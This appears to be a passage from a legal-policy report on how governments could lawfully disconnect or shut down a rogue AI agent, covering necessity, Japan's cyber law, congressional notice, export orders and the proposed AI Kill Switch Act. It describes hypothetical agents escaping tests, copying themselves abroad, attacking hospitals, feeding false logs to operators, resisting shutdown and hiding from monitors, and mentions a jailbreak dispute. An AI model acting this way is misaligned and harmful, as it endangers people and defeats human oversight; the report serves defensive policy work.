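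The commission's commentary allows a plea of necessity despite some uncertainty, if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the peril. But a state invokes necessity for a particular emergency, so a standing authorization can't settle in advance whether the plea will succeed. It can require the duty officer to record why the danger was imminent, which alternatives were too slow and what else was on the server. It could also promise to compensate the server's owner, since the state may have to pay for the damage even if its plea succeeds.

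### One agent on three servers

Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and copies itself to rented servers in Germany, Switzerland and China. At first the copies only steal passwords. A day later they start shutting down ventilators in American hospitals. The times in the table are rough estimates, assuming that investigators have already located the servers.

| Server | During the password theft | During the hospital attack | Time needed |
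|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (ally) | Consent | Consent, or necessity if German police would be too late | Hours for consent, minutes if given in advance |
| Switzerland (neutral) | Consent, probably with Swiss police doing the work | The same, with necessity as a fallback | Hours to a day for consent |
| China (rival) | Consent, which is unlikely | Necessity, or countermeasures if China ignores a request | Minutes to hours for necessity, days for countermeasures |

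During the password theft, no grave peril justifies entering a foreign computer without consent. Under the British view of sovereignty, the United States might not need a justification for a light intrusion, but all three host countries would probably disagree. American networks can still block traffic from the servers without accessing them.

Once ventilators start failing, necessity becomes a plausible justification for acting in all three countries. The United States can invoke it quickly because it doesn't need anyone's permission, but it must be ready to defend the decision afterwards. Self-defense might also be available if the attack kills patients, but it would add little because disconnecting a rented server doesn't normally amount to force.

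China is the hardest case. Asking Beijing first would reveal the model's location, while acting secretly could look like an attack by the US military. The least dangerous option might be to block the server's traffic in the United States and, if that fails, briefly cut its connection while telling Beijing what is happening and why.

### Japan's 2025 legislation

Japan's parliament passed a law on May 16, 2025, that authorizes officials to neutralize foreign servers. The power took effect on October 1, 2026. Jiji Press's *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始* (2026) explains that police will handle most attacks, including those by hacker groups, and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, will join them in serious cases affecting national security. Officials may enter an attacking server and delete the malicious program. The National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs, can discuss a case if necessary.

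An independent commission gives the final permission. It is led by Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. If police have no time to get its approval, they may act first but must notify the commission promptly afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister before acting on a server abroad. A fast response at night would therefore depend on someone at the foreign ministry being available to handle the request.

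Japan's police can act when leaving an attack alone risks serious harm to life, health or property. This test fits a rogue AI better than the one for the Self-Defense Forces, which requires a highly organized and planned act by someone outside Japan. If nobody was directing the AI, the Self-Defense Forces might not be allowed to act, even if they had better tools than the police.

The law doesn't mean that the host country has consented. Experts advising the Japanese government suggested necessity as a possible justification, partly because it doesn't require proving which state is responsible for an attack. Japan Press Weekly, a publication close to the Japanese Communist Party, warns that disabling a foreign server could be a preemptive act of war banned by the UN Charter. This warning goes too far for most operations, because deleting malware rarely amounts to a use of force, but the host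 could still complain that its sovereignty was breached.

Parts of the system are not yet running. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) gives November 23, 2027 as the start date for the government's new powers over communications data. The security company expects officials to be limited in practice mainly by how quickly they can connect clues from different victims, so getting permission may not be the slowest step in Japan either. The communications powers are also the more sensitive part of the system within Japan, because they partly restrict a constitutional right to secrecy, as Japan Today's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers* noted.

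The Japanese government was already under pressure to do more. In early November, it announced an emergency cybersecurity package after breaches at dozens of companies and agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026).

### Consent in advance by treaty

Two countries could agree beforehand on what each may do to a rogue agent on the other's servers. A 2004 agreement between the United States and Liberia is a useful precedent. It lets the United States ask to board a Liberian ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction, and take permission as given if Liberia doesn't answer within two hours.

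An AI treaty could set a shorter deadline for a milder step. For example, it might treat a country that did not answer within 15 minutes as having agreed to a temporary disconnection, but still require express consent for deletion. Governments would probably concede less than Liberia did, because Liberia's ships were on the high seas, while a server is inside the country and often holds other people's files. A treaty would need to exclude hospitals and government systems, ban copying of unrelated files and provide compensation for mistakes.

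The treaty would also have to be reciprocal. If Germany let American officials disconnect a server in Frankfurt, it would expect the same right in Virginia. But the exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only American agencies, so a German officer who had the US government's permission could still be committing a crime under American law. Both countries would have to change their domestic laws before the treaty could save any time.

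### The US–China incident channel

China is very unlikely to give that kind of consent, and the agreement it reached with the United States in September 2026 is far more limited. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel.

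The announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the arrangement as a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent highlighted a different agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

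Nothing announced so far lets either country enter the other's computers or obliges either to shut down an agent at the other's request. But if the United States warned China through the channel that an agent on Chinese territory was attacking hospitals, and China did nothing, the United States would have a stronger legal case for countermeasures. A message could also make Beijing less likely to mistake an emergency disconnection for the start of a military attack.

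Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested unauthorized access by an autonomous agent as one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but in the three-server example China would not be notified until the ventilators started failing. A lower threshold would give both countries the day of password theft to find and disconnect the servers, although each would have to decide how much to reveal about a model that the other might want to keep.

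## Reporting and review after the action

A standing authorization lets an officer act without asking permission, so a superior can review the evidence only afterwards. If a duty officer deletes a program from a clinic's server at 3 a.m., the program may be gone before anyone else examines her reasons.

A later review can limit the damage, for example by getting the server back online, even if it can't always bring the program back. It can deter carelessness, because officers who expect someone to check their reasons will think harder about them. It can also get the clinic paid and take the authority away from people who misuse it. American law on military cyber operations provides for little of this, and mostly requires the Pentagon to tell Congress what it has done.

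### Notice within 48 hours

10 U.S.C. 395 requires the defense secretary to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses of Congress in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation".

Under the current definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, an operation is "sensitive" if it meets three conditions. First, the armed forces must carry it out. Second, they must intend a cyber effect against a country, its proxy forces or a foreign terrorist organization, and the United States must not be in acknowledged hostilities with that target. Third, either planners must expect a medium or high level of side effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation or unwanted detection, or the secretary must consider notice appropriate.

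The second condition doesn't cover a rogue AI system acting for nobody, because such a system is neither a country nor a terrorist organization. Cyber Command could therefore delete one from a server in Finland without having to notify the committees within 48 hours. The definition depends on the intended target, although the committees might argue that the operation had affected Finland if the deletion also took a Finnish hospital offline. The secretary's discretion can satisfy only the third condition, so it doesn't solve the problem.

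FCW's *Congress wants oversight of DOD cyber ops* (2017) describes a House bill with a definition that would have worked better. It was based on where an operation's effects would occur, so it would have covered the Finnish server. Two years later, a House subcommittee complained that the Pentagon's own definition and threshold were "not aligned" with what the subcommittee had intended, according to FCW's *House committee pushes for a window into cyberwar* (2019). Congress amended the definition that year and rewrote it in January 2021.

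The current text can also leave out operations against criminals. It would cover operations against the gang behind the TrickBot botnet only if the Pentagon treated the gang as a Russian proxy force. The Pentagon gained express authority to act against Mexican drug cartels online in December 2023, but the text did not cover such operations until February 2025, when the State Department began designating some cartels as terrorist organizations.

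Section 395 also does not apply to the FBI or to the private firms in the August 2026 hacking program. If the same agent were deleted from two servers, the defense committees might therefore hear about one deletion but not the other, depending on who carried out each one.

### Cyber weapons and quarterly briefings

Section 396 covers some of what section 395 misses. The secretary must notify the same committees within 48 hours of using a cyber capability as a weapon, whoever the target is. But the duty applies only if a military department has already approved the capability as a weapon under international law. A tool that programmers wrote overnight to stop a new agent might not have that approval. Logging in with a stolen password to shut the agent down might not count as using a weapon.

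The secretary must also send the committees the combined results of these legal reviews every quarter. Section 394 of the same title separately requires the Pentagon to brief them each quarter on its cyber operations, including clandestine ones. This requirement applies regardless of the target or the level of risk, so the briefing should include the deletion in Finland. But the committees might not hear about it for three months, and by then the team could have repeated the mistake many times.

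### War powers and covert action

Two older laws require more of the president. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a foreign country while equipped for combat. If Congress doesn't approve the hostilities within 60 days, the president must end them, but can take up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops safely.

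The 60-day limit would probably never apply to an operation against a rogue AI. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that even its bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities," partly because American forces faced little danger, and officers deleting software from an office in Maryland would face even less. Congress has also affirmed, in title 10, section 394 of the U.S. Code, that military cyber operations can be "short of hostilities."

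Under 50 U.S.C. 3093, a president who approves covert action in an emergency has 48 hours to put the required finding in writing. He must normally inform the intelligence committees before the action starts, and if he doesn't, he must tell them later and explain the delay. Clandestine military cyber operations usually need no finding.

| Duty | Deadline | Who is told | Consequence in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
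| Sensitive cyber operation (section 395) | 48 hours afterwards | Four defense committees | None stated for missing the deadline |
| Use of an approved cyber weapon (section 396) | 48 hours afterwards | Four defense committees | None stated for missing the deadline |
| Briefing on cyber operations (section 394) | Every quarter | Four defense committees | None stated for missing the briefing |
| War Powers Resolution | 48 hours after forces go in | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | Hostilities must end after 60 days without approval |
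| Covert action | Normally before it starts | Intelligence committees, or eight congressional leaders in extraordinary cases | No spending without a finding |
| British urgent hacking warrant | Judge decides by the third working day after issue | A judicial commissioner | Refusal ends the warrant |

The covert-action law also forbids a finding that approves something already done. President Reagan had signed such a finding in December 1985 to cover an arms shipment to Iran the month before. A law on rogue AI needs the same ban. Without it, if an officer acts when the trigger hasn't been met, superiors will be under pressure to protect the officer by approving the action afterwards.

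### Whether the reports arrive

Congress has had trouble getting even the rules for cyber operations. MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy* reports that in February 2019 the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and its cyber subcommittee wrote to President Trump asking for NSPM-13, the classified memorandum on approving such operations. They also asked for it at public hearings. According to Roll Call's *House to Trump* (2019), an official replied only that the administration kept Congress "appropriately informed."

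Congress then put the demand into the annual defense act, which Trump signed in December 2019 and which gave the White House 30 days to share the memorandum. A House aide told the Washington Examiner (*Trump signs bill easing congressional oversight of cyber policy*) that this would remove any claim that the law did not require the White House to share it. Committee members read the memorandum in March 2020, several weeks after the deadline.

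Representative Jim Langevin, who had led the effort, complained that the administration had taken more than 17 months to provide the documents. C4ISRNET's *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020) reports that reading the memorandum made him more confident in its checks. If so, the administration had withheld evidence in its own favor. Langevin also wanted measures of success beyond the number of operations. A committee couldn't tell from the number of agents Cyber Command deleted whether it had deleted the right ones.

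A congressional report called the Pentagon's notices of sensitive military operations "untimely and insufficiently detailed," according to Task & Purpose's *Congress To Pentagon*. In 2016 the House passed an intelligence bill that would have withheld $20 million until the Pentagon certified that it was following the rules on intelligence notices (The Cipher Brief's *Forewarned is Forearmed*). Withholding money gives the Pentagon a reason to comply, but it works too slowly to correct a bad trigger during an incident.

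Sometimes nobody knows who is supposed to report. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2019) attributes missing notices about special forces personnel to unclear responsibilities. Congress had not received notice of the reprimands that followed the investigation of a 2017 incident in Niger. Section 395 imposes a different duty, but there too the law should name the official who sends the notice.

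Someone also has to check the files independently, because Congress can't tell from the notices it receives whether others were never sent. In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on 29 FBI applications for national-security surveillance. The FBI couldn't find the supporting files for four of them, and the inspector general found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25. The department later concluded that very few of the errors were material, but a supervisor who read only the finished applications could not have found them.

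### Britain's urgent warrants

British police and intelligence agencies normally need approval from a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, before they hack a device under a targeted equipment-interference warrant. In an urgent case, the official who can issue the warrant may do so without that approval, and a commissioner then reviews the decision.

Section 109 of the Investigatory Powers Act (Part 5, Equipment interference) gives the commissioner until the end of the third working day after the day of issue to decide whether to approve an urgent warrant. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and nobody can renew it. An urgent warrant also expires after the fifth working day unless someone renews it.

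Under section 110 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, if the commissioner refuses to approve the warrant, the agency must stop hacking as soon as possible. The commissioner can order it to destroy what it collected, or allow a little more hacking if that is the only way to stop safely. The refusal doesn't make the earlier hacking unlawful, which protects officers who acted in good faith and makes officials less afraid to seek an honest review. But the owner of the device gets nothing from the refusal. The commissioner doesn't have to consider hearing from the owner either, because the Act limits the term "affected party" to the officials who issued and received the warrant.

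Under the three-working-day limit, a warrant issued on a Friday evening may not get a decision until the end of Wednesday. In 2020, during the Covid pandemic, the government temporarily extended the limit to nine working days. Deleting an AI agent takes minutes, so a refusal that late could affect only what the agency did next.

The British model also fits rogue AI less well than it first appears. The Scottish Government's *Equipment interference code of practice* explains that equipment interference warrants are for obtaining communications, equipment data or other information, which is a different purpose from disabling a program for its own sake. British intelligence agencies can interfere with property under section 5 of an older law, the Intelligence Services Act, and act abroad under section 7. Ministers issued 436 section 5 warrants and 92 section 7 warrants in 2024, none of which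 needed a judge's approval.

### Few refusals, more errors

Those figures come from IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). IPCO supports the judicial commissioners and inspects the agencies they oversee. In 2024 the commissioners considered 3,036 targeted equipment-interference warrants and refused eight, or about 0.3 percent. Of the 3,028 they approved, 565 were urgent. The report doesn't give the number of urgent warrants refused, but even if all eight refusals were urgent, the refusal rate for urgent warrants would be only about 1.4 percent.

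A low refusal rate could mean that agencies prepare their cases well or that judges defer to them. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* favors the first explanation. Some evidence supports it: in 2024 the commissioners asked for more information on 93 applications, across all the powers they review, and approved most of them after receiving an answer or a revised application. A count of refusals misses those corrections. It also can't show what the commissioners would have refused if they had known more, so the inspections matter at least as much.

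IPCO carried out 393 inspections that year. The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors, up from 222 in 2023, seven of which involved targeted equipment interference. IPCO attributes much of the rise to better internal checks. For example, MI5 discovered that one covert camera had stayed accessible past its authorization, reviewed its processes, and found ten more cases of cameras left running or authorizations cancelled late. The National Crime Agency, which handles intercepted communications for police, had a more worrying increase, from 18 errors to 47. IPCO blamed this partly on poor training and failures to follow guidance.

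None of the errors met the legal test for seriousness, which requires significant harm or prejudice to a person. The commissioner has to tell the victim about an error only if it is serious and disclosure is in the public interest, so a person might never find out that an agency hacked their computer by mistake.

In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to show certain assessments even to this office's commissioner, the first such refusal by any public authority, and did not release them until September 2024. The office's budget for 2025–26 was also about 4 percent smaller, and the office warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. A government that relies on later review to check a standing authorization has to fund the reviewers.

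### Paying the bystander

An innocent server owner is unlikely to get compensation under American law. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some suits over federal employees' negligence, but it excludes claims for injuries suffered abroad and claims over decisions that involve policy judgment. A German clinic couldn't use it to recover damages if an officer in Maryland wiped the clinic's files.

The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, but courts have limited that duty in emergencies. In 2020 police in McKinney, Texas, wrecked Vicki Baker's house while trying to catch an armed fugitive inside. A jury awarded her about $60,000. In 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the federal award, holding that the Constitution required no compensation when officers had to damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. The government would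 make a similar argument about a server running an AI agent that was attacking a hospital.

Compensation also affects how carefully an agency acts. In the earlier example, erasing a server made sense only if the chance that it held a rogue agent exceeded 80 percent, because erasing it by mistake would destroy records worth $4 million and leaving a rogue agent running would cost $1 million. If the agency had to pay only a quarter of the owner's loss, a responder who considered only the agency's costs would erase the server once the chance exceeded 50 percent. If the agency paid nothing, the responder would erase it on almost any suspicion.

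Charging the agency for every loss could make an officer hesitate while patients were in danger. It would be better to pay innocent owners promptly from a central fund, whoever was at fault, and to charge the agency only if a reviewer found that the trigger had not been met. The Pentagon's counter-drone law, which already allows claims for lost property, is a precedent for writing compensation into the authority.

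### Records, deadlines and silence

Deleting an AI agent can destroy the evidence that would show whether the deletion was justified. The responder should therefore copy the agent and its logs before erasing them, as the FBI did with web shells in 2021. Someone outside the responding agency should hold the copy offline, because it may contain a dangerous model and the owner's private files. They should destroy it once any dispute is over. If there is no time to make a copy, the responder should record why.

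The responder's superior and an independent judge should be notified within hours of an action. The defense committees could be notified within 48 hours, whatever the target. The server's owner should be told as early as the judge, since the owner may be the first to recognize that the deleted program was legitimate, such as a clinic's scheduling software. The owner should be told by telephone, because an AI agent inside the owner's network could read an email. An owner who disputes the action would also need somewhere to appeal, which a later section covers in discussing the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

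If the responders don't report, they should need the secretary's approval for their next action. That would penalize the failure without leaving hospitals undefended. If the judge doesn't rule within, say, three calendar days, a backup judge should take the case, and if that judge also fails to rule, the government should lose its power to keep the server offline. But before returning the rest of the machine, the responder should have to remove the agent or help the owner isolate it, so that a missed deadline doesn't put a live agent back on the internet.

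## What governments can already order an AI developer to do

A developer can often do more than any government agency to stop its own rogue AI system. It can switch off the copies on its servers and cancel their passwords. Most developers would probably do this without being asked. If one refused, or kept a profitable model running while it investigated, the government would need legal authority to make it act.

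The US government came closest to using such a power in June 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took two of them offline worldwide within hours of receiving a Commerce Department order. Officials were worried about people misusing the models, not about a rogue system.

### The June 2026 export-control order

Anthropic had withheld an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking ability. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, and the more restricted Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered the company to get a license before exporting either model or letting any foreign national use it, even inside the United States. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt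 criminal and civil penalties," according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

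Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a company privately that it needs a license for certain exports. BIS had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but one covering every foreign national was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

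Lutnick's official reason for acting was that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get the models. The dispute with Anthropic was about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help make a working cyber weapon. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

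More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter. A jailbreak that might help a foreign spy agency would also help other users, so the official finding does little to explain why Commerce acted against Anthropic and not its competitors.

On June 26 Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. It had also trained a filter that, by its own figures, blocked the jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time. The order got results, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane noted that he set no criteria for doing so and offered the company no hearing or appeal.

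### Whether using a model remotely is an export

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a model's weights are the clearest target for export law because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights; they send questions over the internet and get answers.

BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The government could respond that a foreign developer can question a model enough to train an imitation on its replies, a method called distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. An expert could do that with a lot of work, yet the export limits on releases to foreigners inside the United States don't cover that version.

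Congress seems to have doubted that the existing rules covered remote use. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled technology.

A court may never decide the question. Legion, a legal-technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger must show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

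Members of Congress also asked about the legal basis. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process for controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five Democratic senators followed with a broader letter (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked which legal authorities the administration would use to restrict models and whether it would again apply export controls to foreigners inside the country. They also asked what authority officials had to demand changes to a model under threat of such controls, and how a company could rebut the evidence or appeal.

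The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, but there is no public record of a reply. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October the administration still had not released its framework for reviewing advanced models.

Even if a court upheld the June order, a similar one would do little against a rogue system. A license requirement forbids a company to export something without a license, but doesn't make it search for escaped copies or cancel their passwords. Commerce could negotiate for those steps, as it did for Anthropic's commitments, but that negotiation took 18 days. Under a similar order, a developer that could verify citizenship could keep a dangerous model running for Americans. If an agent copied its own weights to a server in Finland, the export would already have happened without anyone at the company choosing it.

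### American emergency powers

Three older laws give the president broader powers over private companies: the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Defense Production Act and section 706 of the Communications Act.

| Power | Trigger | What the government can order | Speed | Weak point in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Risk of a listed use, such as foreign military intelligence | A license before exporting a model or releasing it to foreigners | Hours in June 2026 | Remote use may not be an export |
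| IEEPA | Declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | A freeze on property or dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Possibly the same day | An agent that escaped in California may not be a foreign threat |
| Defense Production Act | An order is necessary or appropriate for national defense | Priority for government orders, and allocation of services and facilities | Six hours or more for a company just to accept an urgent order | No record of using it to shut down a product |
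| Section 706 | War or threat of war for wired networks, any national emergency for radio | Closure or government control of communications facilities | Possibly the same day | A runaway program is hard to call a war |

IEEPA becomes easier to use once an agent has moved abroad. If the agent were attacking American hospitals from servers in Finland, the president could argue that the threat came largely from outside the country. He could then forbid American companies to do business with the Finnish host, but that would not shut down the servers. IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials," and Legion argued that Fable's output qualifies. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, which suggests it would hesitate to read the act's general wording as a power to shut down software.

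The Defense Production Act is better suited to getting help than to stopping a product. Its definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the government could order a cloud company to prioritize isolating an AI agent over other customers' work. The act also protects companies from damages for complying with an order, so even a willing company might want an order in case it disconnected a customer by mistake and the customer sued.

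Using the act to dictate how a model works would be new. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke it unless Anthropic allowed unrestricted military use of its technology. Joel Dodge, a specialist in industrial policy, said that no government had used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service, according to Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). To order a shutdown under the act, a government would probably argue that its power to "allocate" facilities includes denying them to a dangerous program. That argument seems weak, because Congress created the power in order to direct scarce resources to defense.

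Section 706 allows the right kind of action, closing a facility, but its conditions fit data centers poorly. Data centers mostly communicate through fiber-optic cables, which the president may close only after proclaiming a war or threat of war. Any national emergency is enough for radio, so it would be legally easier to shut down a mobile-phone network than to disconnect one data center. A court would also have to decide whether a data center that rents out computers is a communications facility.

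Judges often defer to the president on national security, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of that deference. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, the administration labeled the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that on August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled these actions unlawful and said that invoking national security was "not a blank check" for retaliation. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim." The case concerned different laws from those in the table, but an official ordering a shutdown would be wise to record the evidence first.

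### Cutting the power

Neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough to stop a rogue AI system, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists cutting grid power as the last of six escalating responses, after monitoring, voluntary disconnection, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data center and forced disconnection from the internet.

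Each step can fail for a different reason. For example, a developer can't switch off copies on someone else's machines, and blocking every network route to a data center requires contacting many separate companies. Cutting grid power might achieve nothing at first, because data centers have backup power. In two recent cases, backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

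The paper argues that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Judges can issue warrants, as they have for FBI operations against malware, and can order a company to help carry them out. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court approved an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed, partly because the burden on the company was small. The same reasoning would probably support an order to suspend one customer's account, but not an order to take a model away from millions of users.

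### European and British powers

The European Commission has a clearer power over AI developers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate." It doesn't need to declare an emergency or find a foreign threat. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

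The procedure is fairer than the one Anthropic faced, but slower. The Commission normally has to give a developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, although it can shorten this in urgent cases. The larger problem is that the power covers only products on the European market. A model that escapes during internal testing may never have been on that market, and withdrawing a commercial model doesn't stop a stolen copy.

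Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations with almost any content that an Act of Parliament could have, including rules that allow the confiscation or destruction of property. They could therefore order a developer to shut down a model or a data center to disconnect a customer. If waiting for the King's formal approval would risk serious damage, a senior minister can make the regulations alone.

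But there must be an emergency, such as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare through loss of life or disruption of health services, communications or energy. The emergency must have begun or be about to, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. An agent shutting down hospital ventilators would meet this test, but one only stealing passwords probably would not. The regulations must also be proportionate, and a court can strike them down. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government used the power even during the Covid pandemic, so ministers would be using it for the first time while an agent was spreading. They could save hours by drafting the regulations now.

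Britain's Communications Act 2003 has a lower threshold because it doesn't require an emergency. A minister can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend a communications provider's service to protect public safety or national security. Suspending service might disconnect a network carrying an AI agent's traffic, but the Act gives ministers no such power over a developer that isn't a communications provider.

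### What American states can add

States may learn about an incident before the federal government does. California requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law lets officials order a shutdown. California's definition of loss of control requires death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report an agent that escaped and stole passwords but injured no one.

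Governors have separate emergency powers. California's governor can proclaim an emergency over extreme peril to people and property, and can then commandeer private property, with compensation. The statute lists "cyberterrorism" among the possible causes. An AI system's accidental escape isn't terrorism, but the list is not exhaustive, so an escape could still qualify. New York's definition of a disaster includes a "cyber event," which fits an accidental escape better. However, the governor's main power there is to suspend state laws that hinder the response, which doesn't compel a company to do anything.

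A governor's order also applies only within the state. California could perhaps take control of a data center in San Jose, but not of the copy the agent had sent to Virginia.

### Which actions have a lawful route

American officials can always ask a developer to act, and companies have reason to agree. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request in June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary review process. Requests can work within hours, though they are not entirely voluntary when backed by that threat.

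If a developer refuses, the government can restrict foreigners' access to its model, though its legal authority to do so is contested. It can also disconnect the model from federal networks and ask a judge for a warrant covering a particular server. It has no clear power to make the developer withdraw a model from American users or to make a cloud company disconnect a customer within minutes. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the next section examines, would let the Department of Homeland Security order some shutdowns.

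Even a clear power to give orders to developers would not cover some systems. Colgan and colleagues describe a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, retrains it for hacking work and runs it on leased machines. When the resulting agent goes rogue, the original developer cannot switch it off. An order would have to go to the firm or the data center, but the agent is sending the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

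## Writing the trigger for a rogue AI system

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a House bill, would let the homeland security secretary order a large developer to slow or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident." Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu's office published the detailed wording in a draft dated July 13 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* gives the same thresholds and triggers for the bill as introduced.

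### Covered companies and covered incidents

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their systems from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the systems down. Companies would take these steps themselves, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to their servers.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and noncommercial uses. CISA would have to update both definitions every year.

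Four kinds of event count as a covered incident if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
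- A "loss-of-control scenario."

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator." The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

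### Orders, appeals and fines

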